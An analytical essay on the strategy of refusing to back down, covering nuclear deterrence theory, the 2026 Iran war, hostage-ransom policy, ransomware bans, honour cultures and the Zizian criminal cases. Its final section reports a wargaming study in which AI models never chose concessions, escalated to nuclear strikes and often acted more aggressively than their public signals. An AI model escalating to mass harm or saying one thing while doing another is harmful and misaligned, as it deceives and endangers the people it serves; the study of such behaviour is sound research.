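### Real anger and pretended madness

In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, an American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace by mistake, and Soviet forces shot down another over Cuba without Moscow's permission. Neither incident started a war. Pauly and McDermott use the crisis to question part of Schelling's account. They argue that an accident can't start a nuclear war by itself, because a leader still has to decide how to respond, and a calculating leader wouldn't choose to destroy his own country. In their view, brinkmanship works because nobody can be sure how a frightened, humiliated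 or furious leader will decide.

Officials have sometimes openly cited anger. During the 1973 Yom Kippur War, US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger warned the Soviet Union not to send troops to the Middle East. The Soviet ambassador replied that leaders in Moscow "have become so angry, they want troops". In 1991, Secretary of State James Baker told Iraq's foreign minister that Americans would demand vengeance if Iraq used chemical weapons.

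McDermott, Anthony Lopez and Peter Hatemi had earlier argued that the desire for revenge explains why leaders readily commit to retaliation that would gain them nothing. This would make nuclear threats more believable than they would seem from the calculations at the start of this section. But people stay angry after deterrence fails, and Pauly and McDermott doubt that leaders could keep a nuclear war limited. Their examples illustrate how emotion can matter in a crisis but can't establish how often it has been decisive.

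If real anger makes threats believable, a leader might try faking it. President Richard Nixon wanted North Vietnam to think he was obsessed with communism and might do anything to end the Vietnam War. In October 1969, he sent 18 B-52 bombers carrying thermonuclear weapons towards Soviet airspace, where they turned away and circled. He also told Kissinger to tell the Soviet ambassador that the president was "out of control".

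Nixon's act didn't work. A North Vietnamese official, Nguyen Co Thach, later explained that his side could see Nixon gradually withdrawing American troops, so Nixon's "big stick" was getting smaller. Pauly and McDermott think the act convinced the North Vietnamese that Nixon was fully in control and trying to manipulate them. The operation was also dangerous, since two of the bombers flew so close together that a classified report called it unsafe.

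A leader who seems mad has a different problem, because a madman might attack even a target that complies. Roseanne McManus tested this in *Crazy Like a Fox?* (2021), the first large statistical study of the question, using a new dataset of leaders whom others perceived as mad. A reputation for madness made leaders worse at deterring challenges. Once a crisis had begun, it sometimes hurt them too, but it could help under certain conditions. Her earlier case studies suggest that it helps most when others think a leader is extreme about the one issue in dispute and otherwise sane, because an opponent can then expect peace if it leaves that issue alone.

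### Tying hands and sinking costs

Governments have less dramatic ways to make a threat believable. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) divides them into two kinds. A leader ties her hands by creating a penalty that she will suffer only if she backs down, such as the anger of voters who heard her promise to fight, which is called an audience cost. She sinks costs by spending money upfront, for example on mobilising troops, that she can't get back whatever happens.

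Suppose a country loses 10 points if it loses an ally and 15 points if it fights a conventional war. The table shows what happens if its leader uses either kind of signal, each worth 8 points.

| Signal | Loss from giving up the ally | Loss from fighting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 15 |
| Tied hands | 18 | 15 |
| Sunk costs | 18 | 23 |

Only tying her hands makes the leader prefer to fight. Sunk costs add 8 to both columns, so she would still give up the ally. But they can deter a rival by showing how much she already cares about the ally, because a government that cared little probably wouldn't have spent the money.

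Fearon found that leaders in his model do better on average by tying their hands with a pledge, even though this makes war more likely. If the rival attacks anyway, a leader might, for example, fight a war that loses her country 15 units of value to avoid a loss of 10. Leaders in the model never bluff. Fearon acknowledged that real leaders sometimes do, but he did not explain why.

Many actions combine both kinds. Sending troops costs money immediately and also improves a country's chances in a war. Slantchev's models suggest that, for this reason, military moves can make war less likely than other threats do. But Slantchev warns that powerful countries may have to mobilise far more force than the dispute seems to be worth.

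Kai Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* adds two more kinds of cost, those that a government pays in instalments and those that it can later reduce. In Quek's experiments, all four kinds made a signal more believable when the costs were high, but only reducible costs did so when the costs were low. A government may therefore not need to make backing down impossible in order to be believed.

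### Do voters punish leaders for backing down?

Michael Tomz tested audience costs with a survey experiment in his 2007 paper, *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*. He asked 1,127 American adults about a country that sends its army to take over a neighbour. In one version, the US president stayed out of the conflict. In another, the president threatened to use force against the invader but never used it. Disapproval of the president was about 16 percentage points higher after the empty threat.

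Part of that disapproval may be a reaction to the threat itself rather than to the broken promise. In *Decomposing Audience Costs* (2016), Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger found that some people object to a president threatening force in the first place. Carrying out the threat wouldn't please those people, so their disapproval doesn't pressure him to do it.

The historical evidence is weaker still. In *Audience Costs: An Historical Analysis* (2012), Marc Trachtenberg examined about a dozen crises between great powers and found little evidence that audience costs were crucial in any of them. Reiter goes further and argues that governments generally avoid binding commitments for fear of being dragged into the wrong war, and that they word treaties and pledges loosely enough to leave themselves a way out.

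The survey and archival findings can both be right. Voters may well dislike empty threats, while leaders word their statements to avoid making them, and foreign governments don't rely on voters to enforce what leaders say. In any case, a 16-point rise in disapproval resembles the moderate fine in the driving game, which makes a driver bolder but leaves him able to swerve, unlike removing the steering wheel.

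### Does past firmness make the next threat believable?

Leaders often justify fighting over something minor by saying that their credibility is at stake. In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), Daryl Press examined whether opponents judge threats by a state's past conduct, using government records from the crises before the Second World War and those over Berlin and Cuba. In 1958, for example, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to leave West Berlin. He let that deadline pass, then later set another and dropped it too. Press found that Western officials took his threats more seriously over these years, as Soviet military power grew, although they should have stopped believing him if credibility depended on past conduct.

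Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo argued in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015) that a government known for firmness should face fewer crises to begin with, and that studies of crises miss this effect because they leave out the ones that never happened. In their statistical analysis of international disputes, countries that had backed down were more likely to face new challenges later.

These findings are compatible if reputation affects which countries get challenged, while current power and interests matter more once a crisis has begun. They give some support to the chain-store argument but don't show that a country must never back down. Countries that back down may also be weaker in ways the statistics don't measure, and that weakness, rather than their reputation, could attract the next challenge.

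### Is Chicken the wrong game?

Most of this reasoning treats a nuclear standoff as a game of Chicken. Frank Zagare objects in *Perfect Deterrence Theory* that Chicken can't explain peace. If each side would rather give way than fight, each should exploit the other's caution rather than leave things as they are. To explain the long peace of the Cold War, theorists had to assume that leaders were rational when threats deterred them but irrational when they made threats themselves.

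Zagare and his colleague Marc Kilgour instead built models in which countries differ in what they want and make only threats they would want to carry out. In the simplest model, a challenger decides whether to make a demand. If it does, the defender concedes or resists. If the defender resists, the challenger backs down or fights.

| What the challenger prefers | What the defender prefers | Result |
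|---|---|---|
| Would rather back down than fight | Would rather concede than fight | No demand |
| Would rather fight than back down, but likes the present situation better than war | Would rather concede than fight | The defender concedes |
| Likes war better than the present situation | Would rather fight than concede | War |

In the first row, there is peace even though the defender's threat to fight isn't credible. The defender can safely resist because the challenger would back down, so the challenger makes no demand. In the third row, the defender's threat is fully credible but fails because fighting wouldn't hurt the challenger enough.

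A policy of never conceding helps only in the second row. If the defender could bind itself to resist, the challenger would expect a war it doesn't want, so it would not mount a challenge. Against the challenger in the third row, the same policy would cause a war whenever the defender would otherwise have conceded.

Zagare cites several studies in favour of the theory. Paul Huth found that defenders protected allies more successfully when they were firm but flexible and matched their opponent's military moves without exceeding them. Vesna Danilovic found that a country's interests in a region predicted the outcome better than bargaining tactics such as making it impossible to back down. Zagare concludes that conditional cooperation tends to work, while unconditional hard lines generally fail.

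However, one study Zagare cites, by Paul Senese and Stephen Quackenbush, examined 2,536 settlements of conflicts between states from 1816 to 1992 and found that those imposed by one side lasted longer than negotiated ones. Zagare is also judging a theory he helped to create, and governments may take a hard line mostly in disputes that were going to be difficult anyway. Still, there is little evidence that a country becomes safer simply by making itself unable to concede.

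### Did Iran's refusal fail?

On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. *Iran and FDT*, written during the war that followed, calls Iran the closest real example of a country that never gives in to threats and argues that the policy has failed. Decades of sanctions and bombing have devastated the economy and driven out many of the country's richest and most skilled people. The essay suggests that Iran would have done far better to appear harmless while it grew stronger, as China did under Deng Xiaoping.

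Two of its reasons, discussed earlier, are that American administrations change, so each may have to learn about Iran's stubbornness for itself, and that Iran's opponents have a real interest in its nuclear programme and armed allies. The third is that Iran's rulers cannot easily abandon their policy of refusing to yield. That policy grew out of their revolutionary ideology and the memory of the 1953 coup, in which the United States and Britain helped overthrow an elected prime minister. The ruling faction could lose power if it appeared to submit to Washington.

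In Fearon's model, a penalty that large should make a refusal very believable. But according to the essay, it also gives outsiders a reason to interfere in Iran's politics, because they see its stubbornness as an irrational choice by its leaders. An opponent that can't persuade a government may try to replace it. Schelling's house buyer had the same problem when the seller went to the third party to get the bet cancelled.

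The strongest reply is that Iran wasn't following a never-yield policy when it was attacked. It had accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015, and the United States left that agreement in 2018. Rosemary Kelanic (2026) notes in *A security dilemma made worse* that Iran appeared willing to give up its stockpile of highly enriched uranium during talks in Oman just before the war. Iran still insisted on its right to enrich uranium, so it was refusing some demands and bargaining over others.

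It was also unclear what Iran could have conceded to be safe. An article in Small Wars Journal lists the aims America and Israel gave at different times, which included limits on Iran's nuclear work, missiles and allies, and changes to the regime itself. This seems to fall under Schelling's rule that a compellent threat (one meant to make an opponent change its behavior) must make clear how much compliance is enough. Dialogue Initiatives' *The Limits of Coercion* adds that an attack during negotiations strengthened Tehran's belief that talking to the United States was dangerous.

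Iran's threats to retaliate may have been the weaker part of its policy. Reza Asadian's *The Fallout from the Failure of Israeli and Iranian Deterrence* describes how each Iranian response made the next attack on Iran look less risky. After the United States killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in 2020, Iran fired missiles at American bases, but no Americans died, partly because of advance warning. In April 2024, Iran launched more than 200 missiles and drones at Israel, and Israel and its allies intercepted most of them. When Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, Iran's allies in the region largely stayed out of the fighting.

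In Zagare's terms, Iran's opponents apparently came to believe that its retaliation wouldn't hurt enough to make an attack a mistake. Chatham House's *The wishful thinking behind the war with Iran* (2026) describes Iran's earlier restraint as a deliberate strategy of holding capabilities in reserve, but also reports that some took it for weakness. Mild retaliation probably helped prevent a larger war in 2020 but may have made one more likely in 2026, so the case offers no simple lesson about firmness.

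Iran has achieved more by refusing to yield since the war began. It responded by attacking targets in at least 13 countries and choking off shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil. After a ceasefire in April, the United States blockaded Iranian ports to force concessions, but failed. Under a memorandum signed on 17 June, the United States agreed to end the blockade, waive sanctions on Iranian oil and unfreeze Iranian assets. In return, Iran agreed to reopen the strait and resume nuclear talks. By July, Chatham House judged that Iran's red lines were much the same as before the war, except that it had added control of the strait.

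So Iran failed to deter an attack but has so far resisted compellence, which Schelling thought harder to achieve than deterrence. One possible reason is that Iran has more at stake than the United States, although the United States can do more damage at every stage. Kelanic argues that the attacks threatened Iran's existence as a state, which would make conceding look far more dangerous to its leaders. Under the critical-risk formula, if a country's loss from conceding rises from 10 to 50 while its loss from a disastrous war stays at 100, the risk of war it will accept rises from 10% to 50%.

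Analysts of the war often talk about "escalation dominance". Derasat's *Why escalation dominance is not formal game theory but is still useful* defines this as being better placed than the opponent to endure, control or benefit from each stage of escalation, and gives the Vietnam War as a case where the side with far greater military power didn't have it. CEBRI's *Why Deterrence and Compellence Failed Against Iran* similarly concludes that the American shift to compellence increased the burden on Washington without making Iran comply.

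But resisting has not brought Iran peace. The June memorandum collapsed after about three weeks, and the strikes and the blockade resumed. Talks through Qatari mediators ended in early November with altered proposals but no breakthrough, according to Reuters' *Iran says contacts over ending war continue as talks end with* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Iran ready to restart diplomacy if US agrees to Tehran's demands* reports that Iran's foreign minister said on 5 December that his country would return to diplomacy if Washington agreed to measures it wanted, referring to the seven demands Iran had set for rejoining talks and reopening the strait. ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) describes the talks as stalled, with both sides still exchanging strikes, though less intensely than at the start.

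Much of the harm falls on people who had no say in either side's policy. The war has killed or injured thousands, and higher fuel prices have pushed up the cost of living around the world. Iran's new leverage depends on spreading harm this way, and Asadian doubts that the leverage will last. Iran's own exports pass through the strait, and every closure gives its neighbours another reason to build pipelines around it.

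## What has happened to people and governments that made refusal a rule?

Some governments have made refusal a rule in one narrow case, ransom demands from terrorists who kidnap their citizens. The United States and Britain say they will not pay, while several other Western governments reportedly do. Kidnappers take citizens of all these countries, often in the same places, so ransom policy is probably the closest thing to a natural experiment on refusal.

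The American no-concessions rule began as an answer at a press conference. In March 1973, the Palestinian group Black September held two US diplomats in Khartoum and demanded, among other things, the release of the man who had shot Robert Kennedy. President Nixon told reporters that the United States would not give in to blackmail. The kidnappers heard the broadcast and hours later murdered both Americans and a Belgian official. Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, explains that Nixon's reply became general policy without any review of the alternatives.

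### Does refusing to pay prevent kidnappings?

Brazil's experience suggests that conceding invites more demands, but kidnappings also continued in neighbouring Uruguay, whose government refused to negotiate. In September 1969, Brazil freed 15 prisoners to get back the kidnapped American ambassador. Over the next 15 months, guerrillas also seized the Japanese consul general, the German ambassador and the Swiss ambassador, and the government freed 40 prisoners for the German and 70 for the Swiss. Kidnappings declined in both countries by the mid-1970s, mainly, according to Jenkins, because the governments destroyed the groups responsible, often by brutal methods.

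Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, looked for the same effect in worldwide records. They estimated how often terrorists kidnapped people from three groups of countries, allowed for sudden shifts in those rates, and tested whether kidnappings increased after kidnappers won concessions. They concluded that concessions encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings from 2001 to 2013, depending on the group of countries, and 26% to 57% more from 1978 to 2013. In Horner (2016), *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off*, Sandler describes conceding as "trading one for one", since each hostage a government buys back leads kidnappers to take roughly one more.

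The countries compared differ less in practice than in their stated policies. The table, based on figures Jenkins quotes, shows how often kidnappers won some concession.

| Hostages' nationality | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| American | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| British | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| European Union, without Britain | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten countries that reportedly pay | 20.2% | 23.8% |

Even the countries with a reputation for paying made concessions in fewer than a quarter of cases, and someone conceded in about a tenth of the American cases. The study therefore compares governments that concede sometimes with those that concede rarely.

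By contrast, New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken hostage. It covered 1,185 Westerners whom terrorists, militants and pirates captured between 2001 and 2016. They included 225 Americans, 148 Italians, 143 French people and 137 Britons, so the United States and Britain, which had the firmest policies against paying, ranked first and fourth.

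These findings can be reconciled because the two teams asked different questions. New America compared totals between countries. Brandt and colleagues asked whether a group's citizens were in more danger after a concession than they would have been without it. Terrorists may take Americans for publicity whatever the US government does, and might take more of them if it paid. Sandler holds this view, and expects Americans to remain the top target under any policy.

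Totals are also a poor measure of risk unless we know how many people of each nationality were within kidnappers' reach. If twice as many Americans as French people were in dangerous places, each French person ran the greater risk, despite the smaller French total. The totals differ between databases too. Brandt and colleagues recorded 84 American victims after 2001, far fewer than New America's 225, partly because New America included hostages taken by pirates and covered three more years.

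Brandt and colleagues' result also has a weakness, because kidnappings of Europeans may have risen after 2001 for reasons other than ransom. Al-Qaeda's branch in North Africa, for instance, operated in former French territory, where Europeans were easier to find than Americans. Jenkins also describes a 2015 study from West Point, the US military academy, which found that jihadists mostly seized whoever was available. It also found no discernible increase in kidnappings of French people, although the press often accused France of paying ransoms.

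A policy of refusal might fail to deter kidnappers because they don't know about it, don't believe it, or want something other than the government's money. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran to get hostages out of Lebanon, and kidnappers there took new hostages as they released old ones. The US government has also never stopped families and companies from paying, so a gang that kidnaps an American executive can expect his employer to ransom him, however firm the president is.

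Argentina's government refused to make concessions in the early 1970s, and guerrillas turned to corporations instead. Their ransom demands grew from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. The policy may have protected officials, but the guerrillas kidnapped executives, and their employers paid the ransoms.

### What refusal costs the hostage

The evidence on what happens after a kidnapping is much less ambiguous. The table uses New America's counts.

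| Nationality | Taken hostage | Murdered by captors | Share murdered |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 225 | 41 | 18.2% |
| British | 137 | 14 | 10.2% |
| Other Western | 823 | 35 | 4.3% |

Jihadist groups freed 25% of their American hostages and 33% of their British hostages, compared with 81% of those from other European Union countries. In Syria, the Islamic State (ISIS) released 14 of its 16 hostages from continental Europe. It murdered three of its four American hostages there, and the fourth died in captivity.

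Ransom policy probably doesn't account for all of this gap. Jihadists were at war with the United States and Britain, and killing their citizens was a form of revenge. The West Point study found that jihadists murdered 32% of their British hostages, while other kidnappers, who often wanted money and could get it from private sources, murdered 6%. PBS reports that New America's lead author, Christopher Mellon, also pointed to differences in countries' ability to rescue hostages by military force. Rescue attempts are dangerous, and a fifth of those against jihadists killed the hostage.

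After a failed rescue in 2010, French President Nicolas Sarkozy announced a tougher line, with fewer ransoms and more raids. Twelve of the 16 French hostage deaths in New America's database came after that rescue attempt began. The numbers are small, though, and the two changes came together, so their effects are hard to separate. France also still paid some ransoms, including to ISIS in 2014.

Refusing concessions can reduce the number of people kidnapped while making each hostage more likely to be killed. As a rough calculation, suppose that conceding would have led kidnappers to take 87% more Americans, the highest of Brandt and colleagues' estimates, or about 421 hostages instead of 225. If captors had then murdered 4.3% of them, the same share as for other Western hostages, about 18 would have died instead of 41. Conceding would have saved 23 lives, but 196 more people would have been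 kidnapped.

That is the best case for conceding, because Americans might have stayed at greater risk than other Westerners even if a ransom had been offered. If conceding had led to 87% more kidnappings, it would have reduced murders only if it also closed more than about three fifths of the gap between the two murder rates. Nobody knows how much of the gap it would have closed.

The calculation also leaves out the people terrorists kill with the money. Jenkins suggests expressing a ransom as the number of AK-47 rifles it would buy.

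Denying terrorists this money is probably a stronger argument for the policy than deterrence, since it doesn't depend on what kidnappers know or believe about any government. Making this argument also means accepting that the hostage suffers for other people's safety.

Governments can reduce kidnapping without asking this of hostages if they can catch the kidnappers. Jenkins considers arrest and punishment the most powerful influence, and notes that American families routinely pay ransoms in the United States, yet kidnapping is rare there because kidnappers usually go to prison. Killing terrorists is apparently less effective, since Brandt and colleagues found that it generally didn't curb kidnappings.

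### Bans on paying ransomware gangs

Ransomware is software that locks or steals an organisation's data so that criminals can demand money for it. In 2022, North Carolina and Florida became the first American states to forbid public bodies to pay these ransoms. North Carolina also forbids officials to communicate with the criminals. Florida's ban does not cover schools and universities, according to StateScoop.

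Britain is preparing to go further. On 3 December 2026, the government confirmed that it would ban ransom payments by hospitals, schools, councils and operators of critical infrastructure such as power stations, according to the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026). The ban still needs legislation. The Home Office's *Ransomware consultation options assessment* also included a complete ban, but ministers chose to leave most private companies free to pay.

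A partial ban on ransom payments works best if criminals can tell whom it covers. Martin (2026) reports in *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements* that the government won't publish a full list of critical infrastructure operators, for security reasons. Martin also reports that a spokesperson didn't respond when asked how the ban would deter attackers who can't tell whether a victim is allowed to pay.

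Suppose a gang spends £10,000 attacking each of 100 organisations, and ten of them pay £500,000 each. Its profit is £4 million. A ban on paying then covers 20 of the 100, including two that would have paid. If the gang can identify those 20, it has good reason to leave them alone. If it can't, it still makes £3 million by attacking all 100, and the 20 are attacked as often as before but can no longer pay.

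Gangs may also have a reason to attack organisations they know can't pay. In The Record's *An inside look into states’ efforts to ban gov’t ransomware payments* (2022), the ransomware analyst Brett Callow argues that if gangs spared states with bans, other states would adopt bans too. On this view the gang, like the chain store, has a reputation to protect across many encounters. Another analyst, Allan Liska, was surprised not to have seen more attacks on North Carolina, but he was speaking only months after its ban began.

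Liska's data also showed that state bodies were already among the victims least likely to pay, which limits how much a ban can change. He worried that bans could create a new kind of blackmail. If a school secretly pays to keep its pupils' records private, the gang can later threaten to reveal the payment.

There is still little public evidence on whether the American bans reduced attacks. The case for them is stronger where the government also pays for backups and security, because these make refusing less harmful. Liska complained that American lawmakers liked bans because they cost nothing. Britain plans to spend £90 million on helping small and medium-sized businesses.

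### Anger and pride as commitments

The law seldom binds people to a refusal, but Schelling noted that anger can serve as a commitment. The economist Robert Frank extended the idea to other emotions, such as guilt and love, in *Passions Within Reason* (1988).

In one of Frank's examples, Smith is thinking of stealing Jones's $200 briefcase. Jones could get it back by going to court, but he would lose $300 in earnings. If Smith knows that Jones is self-interested and would let the matter drop, he can steal the briefcase safely. But he leaves it alone if he knows that Jones would be furious and go to court whatever it cost him.

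When someone steals from Jones, he loses $300 if he gets angry and $200 if he stays calm. By the break-even rule for refusing threats, his temper benefits him if it prevents more than a third of thefts. But if thieves carry knives and each confrontation costs him an average of $20,000 in hospital bills, his temper has to prevent more than 99% of thefts.

Others have to be able to recognise the emotion, and it has to be hard to fake. Frank and the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested a related ability in 1993 by letting strangers talk for half an hour before playing a Prisoner's Dilemma. The players predicted better than chance who would cooperate and who would defect. Predicting how a stranger will react to a threat may be harder, since most people don't lose their temper during a friendly conversation.

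A 2009 study by Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues supports the idea that such refusals aren't calculated. They used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. In the standard version, rejection leaves both with nothing, and 60–70% of people rejected unfair offers. In another version, the proposer kept his share even if the other player rejected the offer and got nothing. Between 30% and 40% still rejected unfair offers, and about as many did so when the proposer would never find out.

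These people gave up money without punishing or impressing anyone, as Frank's theory would predict if their anger was real. The experiment also illustrates the drawback of anger that people can't suppress, which will sometimes make them refuse when there is nobody to deter. Still, far fewer people refused when refusing couldn't hurt the proposer, so many were evidently responding to the consequences as well.

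### Honour cultures

In some societies, a man's reputation depends on his readiness to answer an insult or a theft with violence. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen argued in *Culture of Honor* (1996) that such norms develop where people own livestock or other property that is easy to steal, and the law is too weak to protect it. They traced the norms of the American South to herding peoples, many of them Scots-Irish, who came from the edges of Britain and settled in the South in the 18th century.

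Cohen, Nisbett and two colleagues tested this at the University of Michigan with white male students from the North and the South. As each student walked down a corridor, a man working for the experimenters bumped into him and called him an "asshole". Observers judged that 85% of the insulted southerners looked more angry than amused, compared with 35% of the northerners. In a second experiment, levels of cortisol, a stress hormone, rose by 79% in insulted southerners and 33% in insulted northerners.

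The third experiment was close to a real game of Chicken. After the insult, a different, very large man walked straight towards the student down a corridor too narrow for both of them. Southerners who hadn't been insulted were the most polite, and stepped aside when he was about nine feet away. Insulted southerners waited until he was about three feet away. Northerners stepped aside at around six feet, whether or not they had been insulted.

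These southerners yielded earlier than anyone until someone offended them, so they didn't have a policy of never yielding. Their politeness may be one of the benefits of living among people who take offence easily. But an insult from one person made them less willing to give way to the large man, who had done nothing to them. Reacting this way is unlikely to deter insults and can easily start an unrelated fight.

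Homicide figures fit part of the argument. Nisbett found that white men in small southern towns and cities committed more killings during arguments than those in the North, but not more during other crimes such as robbery. This suggests that a readiness to fight does not always deter provocation, since the South should otherwise have had fewer deadly arguments.

The evidence for the explanation based on herding is weaker. Nisbett and a colleague had reported more homicides in the southern counties best suited to herding. Chu, Rivera and Loftin re-examined the claim in 2000 and found that the evidence didn't support it once they accounted for other differences between the counties, such as poverty. In 2014, the economist Pauline Grosjean found support for a different part of the theory. She reported that southern counties with more Scots-Irish settlers in the late 18th century still have more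 homicides, but found no such pattern outside the South. She attributes this to the South's weaker institutions.

The laboratory results come from students at one university, and southerners who choose to study in Michigan may be unusual. A Dutch experiment in 2007 partly supports the findings. Hans IJzerman and colleagues had someone bump into and insult male train passengers, and those who cared more about honour reacted with more anger and less fear. The experiment had only 42 participants, and it was not a direct replication because it compared individuals instead of regions.

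A computer simulation that Andrzej Nowak, Michele Gelfand and colleagues published in 2016 suggests that such norms last where the authorities are ineffective. Under those conditions, simulated people who fought back whatever the risk survived, and their numbers rose and fell with those of the aggressors, like predators and prey. When the authorities were reliable, both groups died out. A reputation for fighting back may therefore protect a herder who can't call the police, but mostly endanger his descendants once they have police to rely on.

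### The Zizians

The idea that one should never give in has also come up in a series of American criminal cases. Authorities have linked six deaths since 2022 to a small group that outsiders call the Zizians. The name comes from Jack "Ziz" LaSota, whom authorities describe as the group's leader. Its members appear to share radical beliefs about veganism, animal rights, gender identity and artificial intelligence. LaSota's lawyers say she rejects the name and denies that she and her friends have formed a cult.

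The pseudonymous critic Mojave wrote in *The Zizians* that the group based its conduct on functional decision theory, under which an agent chooses as if its decision also determines what others predict it will do. According to Mojave, members "do not think it is ever valid to surrender", because surrendering means choosing to be the kind of person others coerce. Mojave accepts that this reasoning is often valid, but argues that members applied it everywhere and ignored differences in power. In Mojave's view, people who refuse to surrender when they can't do the other side much harm will end up in jail or dead.

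Mojave's evidence for this is thin. The essay's main example is a 2019 protest in which five masked people screamed at the armed police who surrounded them, and Mojave admits to speculating about their motives. The passages Mojave quotes from the group's writings mostly express strong views about other subjects, such as animals and punishment. In a blog post, LaSota describes killing four ants and mourning them as if they might have been people. A pamphlet from the protest promises that good will punish those who build hell. For the rule against surrender, Mojave offers only two of the group's slang phrases, "nosell" and "collapse the timeline".

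Later reporting doesn't fit a simple rule of never yielding either. Before police arrested LaSota and two companions in Maryland in February 2025, LaSota told a state trooper that they were willing to leave the land where they had parked, though they refused to identify themselves, according to WHYY's *A year after border agent’s killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* (2026). Since then, the defendants have hired lawyers, filed motions and sought bail, and one of the three accepted GPS tracking as a condition of release, according to *‘Zizian’ cult member marked by beliefs about veganism, animal rights, gender identity* (Scolforo and Whittle, 2026).

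The table gives the latest reported status of each case. Its sources are WHYY for February 2026, ABC News' *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (2026) for June, and Fenton (2026), *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*, for November. All of these are accusations that the prosecution still has to prove.

| Event | Charges | Latest reported position |
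|---|---|---|
| Attack on a California landlord in 2022, in which one member died | Two members face charges over the attack | Trial postponed several times; one defendant's case on hold for competency hearings (February) |
| Killing of the same landlord in January 2025 | One member faces a charge of killing him | Awaiting trial (February) |
| Shooting of a couple in Pennsylvania in December 2022 | Their daughter faces charges of murder, burglary and conspiracy | Charged on 24 June; she denies involvement |
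| Shootout in Vermont in January 2025, in which a border agent and a member died | One member faces a murder charge; another is accused of lying to a gun dealer | Murder defendant has pleaded not guilty and could face the death penalty (June) |
| Arrests in Maryland in February 2025 | LaSota and two others face state trespassing, gun and drug charges | Charges pending (June) |
| LaSota's alleged gun possession as a fugitive | Federal gun charge | LaSota will represent herself (November) |

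The district attorney in the Pennsylvania case acknowledged that there was no "smoking gun" (Barmann, 2026, *One of the Zizian Cult Members Has Now Been Charged*).

Whatever the members believed, a rule of fighting every arrest would be a bad application of functional decision theory. Police generally arrest a suspect because of what they think he has done, whether or not they expect him to resist, so his policy does little to prevent the arrest. They also deal with many other suspects and can't let one go for fighting back. If surrendering leads to a month in jail and resisting leads to ten years, a policy of resisting is worthwhile only if it prevents more than 119 of every 120 arrests.

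This mistake may not have caused any of the deaths. Members may have held the belief without acting on it, and plenty of people have studied the theory without hurting anybody. The group's moral views might matter more, since someone who regards eating meat as mass murder may think violence is justified whatever she believes about predictors. Mojave also describes isolation from family and deliberate sleep deprivation, which could impair anyone's judgement. Or people who already hated to compromise may have adopted the theory because it seemed to justify refusing.

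The six deaths may not share an explanation. The Pennsylvania prosecutor described a daughter who was estranged from her parents and did not respond when her mother tried to reconcile. The daughter has suggested in court filings that her father killed her mother and then himself, and she says the authorities framed the defendant in Vermont. Evidence about what the defendants said and expected before each confrontation would help distinguish these accounts, but most of it has yet to come out at trial.

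## How do current AI agents behave when pressed to back down?

People usually explain themselves only after a confrontation, so it is hard to find out what they expected just before it. Researchers can ask AI models for a forecast and a reason before every move. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) did this with three large language models (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) that played the leaders of rival countries in a nuclear crisis.

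### Payne's nuclear crisis games

Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two invented countries loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had more nuclear weapons, and the other had a much larger army.

Every turn, each model assessed the crisis and predicted its opponent's next move. It then sent a public signal and chose an action, which didn't have to match the signal. Both sides chose at the same time, so neither could see the other's choice first.

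The models picked their actions from a ladder of 30 options. Eight were concessions, ranging from symbolic gestures of restraint to complete surrender. One sent all forces back to where they had been before the crisis. The other 21 ranged from diplomatic protests through conventional war, nuclear threats and limited nuclear strikes to an all-out attack on the enemy's cities. The models saw only verbal descriptions of the options, not the number the program gave each one.

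Payne also added accidents. Whenever a model chose a nuclear signal or anything stronger, the program had a 5–15% chance of replacing that choice with an action one to three steps higher. Only the model whose action had changed was told that this was an accident.

No model chose any of the eight concessions. The mildest action the models took was to return to the starting positions, which they chose 45 times in about 650 choices. The table shows how the models did against each other. Its last two columns also include the games in which a model played a copy of itself.

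| Model | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline | Reached the level of a limited nuclear strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 7% |

GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most between games with and without a deadline. Without a deadline, it usually said it would show restraint and then did, and its opponents learned that they could safely escalate further than it would. With a deadline, it reached the level of a limited nuclear strike in every game. In one contest over mineral deposits, it was behind on the final turn. It reasoned that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", so it ordered a limited nuclear strike, and it won the game.

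Payne suspects that GPT-5.2 showed restraint because human raters rewarded harmless answers during its training, and that such training sets a high threshold for escalation without ruling it out. Nobody outside OpenAI can check this. In two of the four deadline scenarios, the models also read that their country or government faced destruction, so the deadline may not have been the only cause of the change.

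When the stakes were low, Claude usually did what it had announced. At the nuclear level, its actions were more aggressive than its signals in well over half of cases. Gemini's actions matched its signals only half the time, and it described its unpredictability as a tool. It won four of its 12 games against the other models.

Threats seldom made an opponent back down. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions that were followed by another turn, and most of those actions were signals or threats, not strikes. For limited strikes and anything above them, Payne gives the rate as 18% in one place and as 4 out of 28, or 14%, in another.

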